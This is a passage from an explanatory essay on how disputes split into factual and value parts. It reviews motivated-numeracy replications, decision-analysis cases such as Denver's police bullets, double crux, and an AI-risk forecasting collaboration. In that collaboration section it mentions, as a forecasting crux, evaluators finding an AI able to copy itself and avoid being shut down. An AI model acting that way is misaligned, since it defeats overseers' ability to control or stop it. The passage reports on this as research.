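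Kahan and colleagues called this motivated numeracy and attributed it to how much effort people put into reading the table. The reading that first comes to mind is always wrong. People who like it stop there, but when people dislike it, the numerate ones look harder and find the right answer, while the others lack the skill to do so.

On this account, numerate people check the evidence only when their first impression bothers them, and they get it right when they do, so they aren't twisting it. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* (2024) makes a related objection, that the mechanism Kahan describes motivates people to reason but doesn't involve motivated reasoning. If that is correct, the result gives less support than he thought to the claim that identity distorts how people weigh evidence.

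The statistical evidence was also weaker than the study's fame suggests. The 20-point difference between the two gaps had a margin of error of 16 points. The top tenth on numeracy included about 110 people, split among four versions.

### What happened in the replications

The first attempts to replicate "motivated numeracy" are hard to class as successes or failures, because researchers use the term for two results. One is that people read data more accurately when the correct answer suits their politics. The other is that this bias is stronger among people who are better with numbers. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2020), in *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, found the first result but not the second and describe their study as reproducing the effect, while later researchers list it as a failure to replicate.

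Connor and colleagues tested 746 people, most of them British, on whether a stricter entry policy had reduced radicalisation among immigrants. Before seeing the data, everyone spent ten minutes researching their topic online, either with a search engine or on a website that pairs articles with rebuttals. Neither method led to better answers than the other, and because everyone did this research, the study can't show whether it helped. The study also had limited power to detect extra bias among numerate people. The researchers had planned for 1,600 participants, and their numeracy test was easy, with an average score of 5.4 out of 7, so it could not identify the very numerate people who had mattered most in the original study.

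*A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), whose researchers registered their plan before collecting data, did not settle the matter either. In *Motivated reasoning, fast and slow* (2021), Strömbäck, Andersson and colleagues say it failed to reproduce the numeracy effect, while others call its results mixed. Strömbäck and colleagues also cite a study of attitudes to refugees in which numeracy protected people against bias.

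Kahan and his co-authors suggested that some replications had failed because their samples were small or unrepresentative. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) tried to address this objection in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*. They recruited 2,355 people from a panel representative of the American population, after checking with one of the original researchers that the panel was suitable. They used the original numbers and tested five issues: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability and taxes.

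Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer suited their politics. Higher numeracy improved accuracy by almost exactly the same amount whether or not the answer suited them. On gun control, the topic of the original 2013 study, the less numerate half showed a 19-point bias and the more numerate half a 2-point bias. This is the reverse of the original pattern, though the difference between the halves could be due to chance.

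Later research has found similar results. In *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments in the United Kingdom with about 1,000 people each. The political version of the table showed whether support for Islamic extremism had risen or fallen in German towns that made it easier to open Muslim prayer rooms. People again did better when the answer fitted their views, and numerate people were no more biased than others. *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy* also found that people read evidence in a biased way, but was inconclusive on whether numeracy changes that bias.

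Gustafsson and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias in the second experiment by showing participants the same table twice, adding percentages the second time. The figures below compare people who scored high and low on a scale of right-wing authoritarianism.

| | Correct answer fits their views | Correct answer goes against their views |
|---|---|---|
| High scorers, counts only | 64% correct | 31% correct |
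| High scorers, with percentages | 64% correct | 62% correct |
| Low scorers, counts only | 66% correct | 47% correct |
| Low scorers, with percentages | 87% correct | 74% correct |

The bias almost disappeared among high scorers. In the first experiment, a written explanation of the calculation had reduced the bias only slightly, perhaps because few people read the explanation carefully. The researchers had no comparison group that saw the plain table twice, so some of the improvement may have come from a second look. Even so, many people accepted an unwelcome answer once it was easy to see.

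Partisan bias in reading data has held up across several countries and topics, although the 9-point average in the largest study is much smaller than the gaps in the 2013 experiment. The figures aren't strictly comparable, since the 2013 ones describe fairly strong partisans. The claim that numerate people are more biased now looks doubtful, so it would be a mistake to discount someone's view of a factual dispute because they are clever enough to rationalise it.

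### Different starting beliefs

A person can read evidence in a partisan way without wanting any particular answer. Suppose Dana is 90% sure that humans are warming the climate, and she meets a scientist she knows nothing about. She gives him a 50% chance of being a real expert. She assumes that real experts get such questions right 90% of the time and that everyone else gets them right 50% of the time.

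If he says that humans are warming the climate, Dana should become more confident that he is an expert. She estimates that a real expert would say this with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and a non-expert with probability 0.5. The chance that he is an expert is then 0.82 ÷ (0.82 + 0.5), or about 62%. If he denies it, the chance is 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.5), or about 26%. A sceptic who is 90% sure of the opposite will reach the opposite conclusions. This is the pattern in the study of experts, and neither Dana nor the sceptic has been unreasonable.

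*Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) explains that people usually already believe what they want to be true, so explanations based on desires and explanations based on prior beliefs predict the same behaviour. James Druckman and Mary McGrath made this criticism of research on climate beliefs in 2019. People may also want to be accurate but disagree about which sources are reliable.

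The objection is weaker against the table experiments, which asked what the numbers showed rather than what effect gun bans have. Prior beliefs shouldn't change the answer to that question, but they could affect how much people check their work. If an answer contradicts everything you have read about gun control, it is sensible to suspect that you have made a mistake.

One way to test the objection is to adjust for people's prior beliefs, as Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand did in three studies. They found that political identity still affected how people judged evidence, but found no sign that this effect was stronger among better reasoners. Better reasoners did rely more on their prior beliefs, which may explain some of the earlier results. Stagnaro and colleagues made a similar adjustment, and the effect of politics fell only from 9.3 to 8.1 points. Hutmacher and colleagues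 describe a 2024 experiment by Celniker and Ditto in which people judged the quality of a study, some without knowing its results. Both prior beliefs and preferences about the policy contributed to biased judgments.

Adjusting for prior beliefs can't fully settle the question. People may hold those beliefs because they wanted to, for instance if they chose news sources that told them what they wanted to hear. The political scientist Andrew Little has also shown that, in one natural model, a person with a preferred conclusion responds to new information exactly as an impartial person with a different starting belief would.

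When impartial people get new evidence, they multiply their odds on a claim by the strength of that evidence. Suppose Erin's past evidence supports even odds, but she wants the claim to be true, and this always makes her odds three times what her evidence supports. She reports odds of 3 to 1. Then she reads a study whose result is twice as likely if the claim is true, and she reports 6 to 1. Frank has no wishes in the matter, but his past evidence supports odds of 3 to 1. After reading the same study, he also reports 6 to 1. Nobody could tell from their responses to the study whose odds were inflated by a wish.

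*The Fake News Effect* (2020) reports a better test. People guessed the answer to a political question, choosing a number they thought equally likely to be too high or too low. They then got a message saying that the true answer was higher, or lower, than their guess, and judged whether the message came from a reliable source. An impartial person would trust both messages equally, however strong their prior beliefs, because they considered both equally likely to be true. But people gave more credit to messages that favoured their party. Age, income and religion made little difference to the size of this bias.

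*Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (2026) reports a nonpolitical experiment in which participants judged which of two abstract states was true, using signals that they could interpret by either of two models. The researcher sometimes made one state more profitable for them. About 60% of participants behaved roughly as probability theory recommends, and the payoff shifted their reported beliefs by only 0.5 percentage points. Another 17% tended to adopt whichever model fitted the signals best, and the payoff shifted their reported beliefs by 8.4 points. Wanting something to be true can change what people report believing, but the effect differs greatly from person to person, and money is a different motive from belonging to a group.

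Together, these studies suggest that prior beliefs explain part of the partisan pattern and that what people want to be true explains another part. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much each explains.

### Cheering for a side

People may also give answers they don't believe. A Republican who tells a survey that unemployment rose under a Democratic president may be expressing disapproval of the president, without having any firm view about unemployment.

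If people sometimes give partisan answers they don't fully believe, paying them for correct answers should shrink the gap between the parties. John Bullock and colleagues tested this in two experiments published in 2015, using questions on which Democrats and Republicans usually give different answers. In the second, small payments for correct answers reduced the gap by about 60%. When the researchers also paid a smaller amount for "don't know", the gap fell by about 80%. Many people who had given a partisan answer apparently knew they were unsure of the correct one. In the same year, Markus Prior, Gaurav Sood and Kabir Khanna found that payments and on-screen requests to answer accurately each reduced partisan differences in what people said about the economy.

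These results suggest that ordinary surveys exaggerate factual disagreement, perhaps by a lot. The table experiments may exaggerate it too. Gustafsson and colleagues, for example, paid every participant £1.50 regardless of their answers, and note that a mistake cost participants nothing.

Paying people for correct answers does not always reveal what they believe. Someone who distrusts official statistics may give the official figure to collect the money while still believing something else. The method also requires an answer that researchers can mark as correct, so it works for last year's unemployment rate but not for whether a gun ban would reduce crime next year. The second kind of question matters more in most policy disputes.

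### Disliked policies and moral verdicts

In the cases so far, people defend a factual belief because of what they already think or whose side they are on. They may also reject a fact because they dislike its implications. Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay called this solution aversion in a 2014 paper.

In one experiment, Republicans and Democrats read that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees this century, along with a proposed response. When the response was government regulation, such as a tax on emissions, 22% of Republicans accepted that temperatures would rise at least that much. When it was free-market technology, 55% did. The proposed response did not affect Democrats' answers. Liberals who favoured gun control reacted similarly to Republicans, playing down the number of violent home break-ins when the proposed solution was looser gun laws.

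Kahan's group found something similar in *Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment*, a study of 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people in England. Participants who first read about geoengineering, meaning large technological projects to counteract warming, disagreed less along cultural lines than the others did about whether a climate study was valid. This finding fits both solution aversion and Douglas and Wildavsky's original theory, in which people who admire business dismiss pollution because of the regulations it would justify.

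The policy could instead be affecting how much people trust the source. A Republican who reads a warming forecast alongside a call for new taxes may conclude that the writer is a political opponent, and so believe the forecast less. Campbell and Kay's result would then be another case of people judging a source by what they already believe.

Moral judgments can affect factual beliefs in the same way. Brittany Liu and Peter Ditto found in 2013 that the more people considered an act wrong in itself, the fewer benefits and the more harms they expected from it. That could mean that people condemn acts they expect to do harm, so Liu and Ditto also had people read essays arguing that the death penalty was inherently moral or inherently immoral, with no information about its effects. The essays changed what readers believed about its benefits and harms.

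This is the clearest evidence that a value can produce a factual belief, because the essays gave readers no new facts about effects. The same effect may explain why the Californians surveyed by Ellsworth and Ross endorsed every reason on their own side of the death penalty debate. It's uncomfortable to think that executions are wrong and also that they save innocent lives, and deciding that they save nobody removes that conflict.

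### What this means for dividing a dispute

People who appear to disagree about facts may actually disagree about values. Suppose Ana says a lower speed limit would prevent 4 serious injuries a year, and Ben says it would prevent only 1. If Ben's figure comes from his dislike of being told how to drive, and the town lists the disagreement as factual, it will look for injury data that may not change his mind.

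But Ben may also have good reasons for his figure, or not really believe it. Each possibility calls for something different:

| Why Ben says 1 | What would suggest this | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| He has seen different evidence or trusts different sources | He gives a similar estimate for a town where he never drives | Evidence from a source that he and Ana both trust |
| He is cheering for his side | His answer changes when he can win money by being right | A bet, or an easy way to say "I don't know" |
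| He dislikes the policy or thinks it wrong | He accepts a higher number of preventable injuries when the proposed remedy is safer junctions | Discussing his objection to the policy directly, and estimating injuries separately |
| His friends would think less of him for agreeing with Ana | He gives a different answer in private | Private answers, or a messenger from his own group |

The remedies are less certain than the diagnoses. To counter identity protection, Kahan and colleagues recommend preventing facts from becoming group symbols, which is little help once they already have. His group has also suggested exercises in which people affirm their worth before looking at threatening evidence. Connor and colleagues are sceptical because those exercises come from a line of research that has replicated poorly. Hutmacher and colleagues suggest appealing to values a person already holds, for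 example by presenting climate policy to a conservative as protecting God's creation. That may win support for the policy, but it doesn't show that the person has changed their mind about the climate.

Presenting the evidence more clearly is worth trying early, since it takes little effort and doesn't require anyone to guess at motives. If Ben has misread a table of casualties, showing him percentages might be enough to correct the mistake.

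Guessing at people's motives is risky. The experiments detect bias by comparing groups of people who saw different versions of the same material, but one person's answer doesn't show what produced it. Ana can't tell from Ben's estimate alone whether his values shaped it, and he could accuse her of the same bias.

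## How can a dispute be divided into its factual and value parts?

People can divide a dispute by answering its factual and value questions separately, without guessing at one another's motives. Someone can then combine the answers in different ways to see which differences change the recommended action. Psychologists, decision analysts and forecasters have each developed methods of this kind.

### Choosing a police bullet in Denver

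In 1974 the Denver Police Department decided to replace its round-nosed handgun bullets because it thought they did too little to stop a person from firing back. The chief recommended hollow-point bullets, which supposedly flatten on impact and so stop people more effectively while penetrating and ricocheting less. The American Civil Liberties Union and minority groups objected that these were outlawed "dum-dum" bullets that caused worse injuries. A draft law, *Ordinance to Prohibit the use of hollow-pointed ammunition by Denver Police* (1974), would have banned them. Both sides appealed to ballistics experts.

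The psychologist Kenneth Hammond and his colleague Leonard Adelman thought the city was confusing the question of what a police bullet should do with the question of what each bullet does. According to Dhami and Mumpower (2018), in *Kenneth R. Hammond’s contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, policy makers had ended up acting as unqualified ballistics experts, and the experts as poor policy makers.

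Hammond and Adelman first found out which effects of a bullet mattered to the policy makers: how well it stops an attacker, how likely it is to cause serious injury, and how likely it is to harm bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated each bullet on these three effects, without having to say which bullet the police should use. Finally, Hammond and Adelman gave each effect a weight, multiplied each bullet's ratings by the weights, and added up the results.

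Here is how the calculation works with invented numbers. Experts rate three bullets from 0 to 100, and higher is always better.

| Bullet | Stops an attacker | Avoids serious injury | Spares bystanders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 30 | 50 | 30 |
| P | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Q | 90 | 20 | 55 |

Suppose a police officer puts 60% of the weight on stopping an attacker, 10% on avoiding injury and 30% on sparing bystanders. Bullet Q then scores 0.6 × 90 + 0.1 × 20 + 0.3 × 55 = 72.5, P scores 60 and the old bullet scores 32. A civil liberties campaigner who puts 60% on avoiding injury and 20% on each of the others gets 41 for Q, 60 for P and 42 for the old bullet. If the city considers only Q and the old bullet, the officer prefers Q and the campaigner prefers the old bullet. But both prefer P to the old bullet, and the campaigner ranks P first.

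Denver had an option like P. Hammond and Adelman weighted the three effects equally and identified a bullet that stopped people more effectively than the old one, was less likely to cause injury and was less of a threat to bystanders. The police department and the city council both accepted it.

This bullet was better on all three counts, so anyone who cared only about those effects should have preferred it to the old one, however they weighted them. The city could therefore improve on its old bullet without deciding how much an injured suspect matters compared with an injured officer. The weights mattered only for comparing the new bullets with one another. If every bullet that stopped people better had also injured them more, the two sides would have had to agree on weights, and the formula would not have helped them do that.

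Equal weights are also a value judgment. Dhami and Mumpower report that the experts' ratings for injury and for harm to bystanders were almost perfectly correlated. If so, equal weights in effect put two-thirds of the total on whatever those two ratings had in common, and someone who cared mainly about stopping attackers could reasonably have objected.

*An Evaluation of Police Handgun Ammunition*, a 1975 federal report, treated the wider controversy mostly as a shortage of technical answers. It noted, for example, that some medical examiners saw no difference between wounds from different bullets. Tests could help show whether the wounds differ, but not how much a worse wound should count against a bullet that protects an officer.

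Adelman later concluded that policy makers should be responsible for value judgments and technical experts for factual ones. Proposals for a "science court", in which scientists would rule on disputed facts, are based on the same division of labour.

### Working out people's weights from their judgments

An analyst can ask people for their weights, but Hammond was better known for inferring them through a method called judgment analysis. A person judges many cases that differ in several ways, and the analyst uses a statistical technique called regression to find the weights that best reproduce those judgments.

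In an early test, one of Hammond's students had ten clinicians estimate the intelligence of 78 patients from their responses to inkblots. A formula fitted to a clinician's judgments of 39 patients predicted the same clinician's judgments of the other 39 well, with a median correlation of 0.85. These were factual judgments, but the same calculation works for value judgments. If a city councillor rates 40 imaginary bullets for how desirable they are, the ratings will show roughly how much of one effect the councillor would trade for more of another.

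Judgment analysis can also reveal disagreements that come from inconsistent judgment rather than from differences over facts or values. In a series of experiments, researchers paired people who weighed the same information differently and had them solve problems together. The partners' weights gradually became more similar, but they kept disagreeing because they applied their new weights inconsistently. Berndt Brehmer found in 1976 that this inconsistency caused more of the conflict than the differences in weights. Dhami and Mumpower call such cases, in which people agree in principle but not in practice, false disagreement.

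The tasks in those experiments had correct answers, so the results don't show how often inconsistency causes disputes about policy. But a councillor who rates the same bullet differently on Monday and Thursday could easily appear to have changed values. Hammond and Brehmer built a computer program, POLICY, that let people see their own weights, compare them with other people's and see the effect of changing them. Such feedback helped people reduce conflict faster.

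The opposite mistake is false agreement. If the bullets that spare bystanders also cause the fewest serious injuries, a person who cares only about bystanders and a person who cares only about injuries will rank the bullets in the same order. They will discover their disagreement only when they consider a bullet that does well on one count and badly on the other.

### Swapping beliefs and values

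Decision analysis represents a choice with one set of numbers for how likely each outcome is and another for how good it would be. Multiplying the two for each outcome and adding up the results gives an option's expected utility, and the usual rule is to choose the option with the highest. According to *Decision Analysis for Practitioners* (2025), theorists have proved that anyone whose preferences obey certain axioms can be described with such numbers. Real people often violate the axioms, so the numbers may fit them only roughly.

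The swap test combines one side's probabilities with the other side's values and checks whether the best option changes. Ana and Ben's dispute over the speed limit was a simple case.

Maguire and Boiney (1994), in *Resolving Environmental Disputes*, used decision analysis on a dispute in Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, between the government and advocates of captive breeding over how to manage the endangered northern white rhino. Some invented numbers can show how a swap would work in such a dispute. Suppose both sides value the rhinos' survival in the wild at 100 and their extinction at 0, but the advocates value survival in captivity alone at 80 and the government values it at 60. Both sides think captive breeding has a 60% chance of success, but the advocates think a herd left in the wild has a 30% chance of surviving, while the government thinks it has a 70% chance.

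| Whose beliefs | Whose values | Leave in the wild | Capture and breed | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breeders' | Breeders' | 30 | 48 | Capture |
| Breeders' | Government's | 30 | 36 | Capture |
| Government's | Breeders' | 70 | 48 | Leave |
| Government's | Government's | 70 | 36 | Leave |

Here the better option depends only on whose beliefs we use. The two sides have different values, but swapping those values doesn't change which option either side should prefer. If the government valued survival in captivity at only 20, capture would score 12, and the government would want to leave the rhinos alone even if it accepted the breeders' forecast.

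The test can miss a value disagreement because it tries only the two forecasts that the sides hold. In the table, the breeders prefer capture if the herd's chance of surviving in the wild is below 48%, and the government prefers it only below 36%. If a good study put the chance at 40%, they would still disagree, even though the swap made the dispute look purely factual. Values between the two forecasts are therefore worth trying as well.

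Analysts call this sensitivity analysis, which means changing one input at a time to see which changes matter. Maguire and Boiney used it to focus the discussion on the few inputs where the two sides were most likely to reach agreement, either through more information or through persuasion and compromise. They also developed three new options, including an ordinary compromise between the original positions and one that combined the two sides' different aims and abilities so that both gained.

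Their third option was a contingency plan, which uses the factual disagreement instead of trying to resolve it. For example, the sides might agree to leave the rhinos in the wild but capture them if the herd falls below a certain size. The government would accept this because it expects the herd to stay above that size, and the breeders would accept it because they expect the herd to fall below it. The plan fails if the herd shrinks too quickly for anyone to act.

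Maguire and Boiney used hypothetical inputs that they considered typical of the two sides' positions. Their study therefore shows how the analysis works, but not whether real opponents would supply such numbers or accept the result.

### Looking for a double crux

Filling in a table of probabilities and values is a lot of work, and many people would rather talk. Double crux is a way to structure that conversation. It comes from the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning.

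Suppose you think that middle school students should wear uniforms, and your friend thinks they shouldn't. You both look for a statement that you believe and your friend doesn't, and that could change either person's mind about uniforms. CFAR's example is that uniforms reduce class distinctions by making it harder for students to judge one another's clothes. Finding out whether this is true would lead you to agree, because you would give up on uniforms if it were false and your friend would accept them if it were true.

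The procedure goes roughly like this:

1. Define the terms and choose a specific case, because people often disagree less once they remove the ambiguity.
2. Write down your own cruxes separately, so that neither person copies the other, and then compare lists.
3. Imagine that the shared crux has turned out each way, and check whether you would really change your mind.
4. If the crux is too vague to investigate, look for a crux of the crux, and continue until you reach something you can research.

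A perfect double crux requires the two people to have nearly the same threshold. The number of injuries isn't one for Ana and Ben, because any figure between their thresholds leaves them on opposite sides. So if two people can find a yes-or-no factual question that would settle the matter for both of them whatever the answer, they have no remaining value disagreement about that policy. If they can't find one, they may have a value disagreement, or they may not have looked hard enough.

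CFAR designed the technique mainly for factual disagreements. It lists confidence in objective truth as a prerequisite, and advises people to discuss what they could observe rather than what is good or bad. If your friend thinks schools have no right to tell children what to wear, the two of you could spend an hour on evidence about class distinctions that was never going to change your friend's mind. To avoid this, CFAR encourages people to say when an argument wouldn't change their mind.

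The evidence that double crux works is mostly the experience of people who teach it. Sabien's *Double Crux*, a later version from CFAR's handbook, labels its material "Preliminary/tentative". There is better evidence about a larger, more numerical search for cruxes.

### Eight weeks of arguing about AI risk

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on threats to humanity. Its participants included specialists and "superforecasters", people with proven track records in forecasting. The two groups disagreed most about AI. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that the groups discussed the threats for four months and had incentives to share their best arguments, but neither materially changed the other's views.

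The institute then tried a smaller and more intensive project. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes this adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why and to identify evidence that would change their minds. The researchers recruited 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The two groups considered whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which the researchers defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

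Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They read background material, argued on an online forum and had one-to-one calls in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. The researchers and participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes, most of which would have an answer by 2030. The researchers turned 33 of the most promising into questions for quick forecasts and asked for more careful forecasts on four. For each of the four, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if the event happened.

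| | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Even this small change was not entirely due to the discussions. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because of how governments and the public were responding to AI at the time.

### Measuring how good a crux is

Rosenberg and colleagues rated their cruxes on two measures. Value of information is how much a person should expect the answer to a question to change their belief. Value of discrimination is how much two people should expect the answer to change the gap between their beliefs.

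The researchers illustrate value of information with a concerned participant who puts the risk of catastrophe at 25%. This person gives a certain event a 20% chance of happening, and would put the risk at 6.2% if it happened and 29.7% if it didn't. The weighted average, 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7, should equal the current 25%, because anyone who expected the answer to lower their estimate on average should lower it now. But the answer will still change the estimate, by 18.8 points in one case and 4.7 in the other, or about 7.5 points on average. At least half the participants in each group had some question that was about as informative as this one. By the researchers' measure, learning the answer to such a question is 5–10% as informative as learning whether the catastrophe happens.

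Value of discrimination is less intuitive, because a question can be informative to two people without bringing them closer together. For example, a concerned person and a sceptic might be waiting to see whether evaluators find dangerous abilities in an AI system. The concerned person puts the chance at 60%, and the sceptic puts it at 10%.

| | Concerned person's estimate | Sceptic's estimate | Gap |
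|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 25% | 1% | 24 points |
| If evaluators find dangerous abilities | 35% | 5.5% | 29.5 points |
| If they don't | 10% | 0.5% | 9.5 points |

The concerned person should expect an average gap of 0.6 × 29.5 + 0.4 × 9.5 = 21.5 points, and the sceptic should expect one of 11.5. Each expects the gap to narrow because the other person's estimate will move. If they agreed on how likely the finding was, they would expect both estimates to stay the same on average, so the average gap would be at least the current 24 points. A useful double crux therefore has to be something the two people disagree about.

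One of the best cruxes in the actual study resembled this example. It was whether, by 2030, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, or a similar group would find that an AI could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. The researchers expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of roughly 5%.

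### Why the gap stayed open

The two groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so a simple misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result. Their cruxes were mostly different. The concerned group's best cruxes tended to be about research on making AI safe, while the sceptics' tended to be about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. Evidence that would satisfy one group would often not change the other's view.

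Another informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. This could reflect group loyalty, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants would take a change of mind among people they trust as a sign of important new evidence.

The groups also started from different assumptions. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has, and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group gave such arguments more weight and pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. This disagreement about which evidence to trust doesn't depend on what anyone wants to happen.

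The probability of a catastrophe is a factual question, so the remaining gap is entirely a disagreement about facts. Two groups of thoughtful people can argue in good faith for eight weeks and still disagree about a fact, so a dispute that continues after long discussion is not necessarily about values.

A large factual disagreement may also matter less to policy than it seems. One sceptic argued that governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying as to a 25% chance, because both are far too high. In the swap test, this person could adopt the other side's forecast without changing what they wanted governments to do. The study didn't test whether most participants shared this view.

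The researchers chose the 22 participants because they disagreed strongly, so the results don't show how discussion would affect people with milder views. Scientists who join adversarial collaborations seem somewhat more flexible. In the survey in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of responses reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change and 41% said that it was complicated. Scientists can often test their disagreement by running an experiment together, which isn't possible for questions about the year 2100.

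Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall on 38 short-term questions from the earlier tournament that had answers by mid-2025. But both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters had given only a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, and it did so that month. That is a reason to give less weight to their forecasts of AI abilities, but it is much weaker evidence about whether those abilities will cause a catastrophe.

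### Asking what people would support if the facts were different

The most direct method is to ask people what they would support if a certain fact were true. Ellsworth and Ross did this when they asked Californians about deterrence and the death penalty. Repeating the question with different figures reveals more, because it shows the figure at which each person's answer changes.

Suppose a school asks 100 parents whether they would support uniforms if uniforms cut bullying by various amounts. These answers are invented:

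| Assumed fall in bullying | Support uniforms | Oppose uniforms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 80 |
| 10% | 45 | 55 |
| 20% | 65 | 35 |
| 30% | 80 | 20 |

Twenty parents want uniforms even if uniforms don't reduce bullying, and 20 oppose them even if bullying falls by 30%. The other 60 have thresholds in between. If good evidence puts the fall at 10%, 45 parents will support uniforms and 55 will oppose them, and that split is an estimate of the value disagreement that remains. The table also shows that it would be useful to research whether the fall is closer to 10% or 20%, because a majority opposes uniforms at 10% and supports them at 20%.

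As in the death penalty survey, answers may also depend on other factual beliefs. A parent who imagines a 30% fall in bullying may also imagine better exam results, and another may oppose uniforms because of their cost, no matter how much bullying falls. The school can reduce this problem by stating the cost and the effect on exams in the question. If it also varies them, it is close to doing judgment analysis.

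Rosenberg and colleagues also asked conditional questions, but about beliefs instead of policies, so forecasters were meant to consider what else an assumption implied. If evaluators found that an AI could copy itself, that would suggest that AI was advancing quickly in other ways, and a good forecaster should take this into account. Someone who wants to isolate a value disagreement needs people to ignore such implications, which is difficult.

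People may also change their threshold after seeing the evidence, as some participants in the food stamp experiment seemed to do. Writing the threshold down beforehand makes the change visible but doesn't prevent it.

### What each method needs from people

The methods depend on different things, so the best choice depends on who is arguing and about what.

| Method | Do people need to know their own weights? | Do values need to trade off? | Do the sides need to cooperate? |
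|---|---|---|---|
| Judgment analysis | No, but they need to judge consistently | Yes | They need to answer honestly |
| Swap test | Yes, unless an analyst infers them | Yes | No, though the result may misrepresent them |
| Double crux | They need to know what would change their mind | No | Yes |
| Conditional questions | They need to predict their own reactions | No | They need to accept the assumption |

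People often don't have fixed weights to report. In some experiments, people were willing to pay more for a better video recorder than for cleaner air when they considered each separately, but preferred the cleaner air when they had to choose between them. An analyst who asked only one of these questions would get a weight that looks precise but conflicts with people's answers to the other. Asking both takes longer, but it shows how much to trust the weights.

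Weights also poorly describe the views of anyone who, like Carla, thinks an action is simply forbidden. If someone believes the police may never use expanding bullets, the analyst can exclude those bullets before calculating any scores, but then that person's view decides the matter for everyone. Giving the objection a large weight instead implies that a large enough benefit could outweigh it. A conditional question at least lets the person state the view correctly, by answering "no" at every figure.

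People may exaggerate their weights when the weights affect the decision. Suppose Denver had averaged the weights of the invented police officer and campaigner. With their honest weights, bullet P beats bullet Q by 60 to 56.75. If the officer claims to care only about stopping attackers, Q wins by 65.5 to 60. The campaigner has a similar reason to exaggerate. One protection is to use the weights only to find out where people disagree, and leave the decision to a vote or negotiation.

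Double crux needs the most goodwill. CFAR describes a version for when only one person knows the technique, but warns that asking a hostile person about the reasons for their beliefs can sound like a trap. A swap test needs none, because an analyst can estimate both sides' numbers without their help, as Maguire and Boiney did. The sides may then reject the analysis because they don't think it represents their views.

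Few councils or families can spend 80 hours a person on a disagreement, which is one reason people are interested in whether language models could extract premises from what the participants have already written. For a group with a free afternoon, conditional questions are probably the best place to start. If most people's answers depend on one figure, the group should try to find that figure. If the answers hardly change with the facts, the group can use judgment analysis to see which outcomes people weigh differently, and may find an option that both sides prefer to what they have now.

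## What happened when institutions gave the facts to experts and the values to the public?

In Denver, two psychologists gave the factual questions in a single dispute to ballistics experts and the value questions to the city's policy makers. Others have tried to make this kind of division permanent, so that voters or officials always decide what to do about the experts' answers.

The record is mixed. The science court never got the full-scale test its supporters wanted. American regulators separated assessing risks from deciding what to do about them, but their advisers later wanted the public involved in the assessment too. Futarchy, which replaces the experts with betting markets, has had only small trials.

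### The science court

In 1967 the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed an "Institution for Scientific Judgment", which journalists later renamed the science court. In *Science Court*, Jurs (2010) traces it to three rules: separate the scientific part of a decision from the moral and political part, separate the judges from the advocates, and publish the results.

President Ford's administration set up a task force on the idea, with Kantrowitz as chair. Its 1976 plan went roughly like this:

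1. Experts on each side list the facts they think matter. A referee finds out which facts both sides accept and tries to reword the others so that evidence could settle them.
2. The experts argue about the remaining claims and question one another in front of a panel of judges. The judges are scientists from neighbouring fields with no stake in the dispute.
3. The judges publish the agreed facts, their rulings on disputed ones, and a list of points on which the evidence is too weak for a ruling.

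Kantrowitz (1977) wrote in *Science Court Experiment* that the court would make no policy recommendations and that its findings would stand only until new evidence appeared. In a dispute over nuclear power, for example, the judges could estimate how many cancers a given amount of radiation would cause, but not say how many a country should accept in exchange for its electricity.

That example comes from the sociologist Allan Mazur, who had independently thought of a similar procedure and joined the task force. Mazur (1993), in *The Science Court*, recalls that about 250 people came to a meeting on the plan in September 1976. The anthropologist Margaret Mead arrived as its most famous critic but endorsed a trial. By January 1977, the leaders of the main American scientific societies had endorsed one too. The plans faded after Jimmy Carter replaced Ford and the new White House had other priorities.

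### A trial on high-voltage power lines

Mazur did test the referee's job on a smaller scale. He, Marino and Becker described the results in *Separating Disputes over Facts from Disputes over Values*.

Utility companies wanted to build 765-kilovolt power lines in upstate New York. Andrew Marino and Robert Becker, who worked at a veterans' hospital in Syracuse, had testified that the lines' electromagnetic fields might be dangerous. Mazur asked them and four experts on the other side to help him list the facts in dispute. Only Marino and Becker wrote a list, and most of the other experts called it vague and untestable.

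| Claim on the first list | Problem |
|---|---|
| The fields can cause biological effects in people | "Biological effects" covers almost anything, and a critic would have to prove that no effect is possible |
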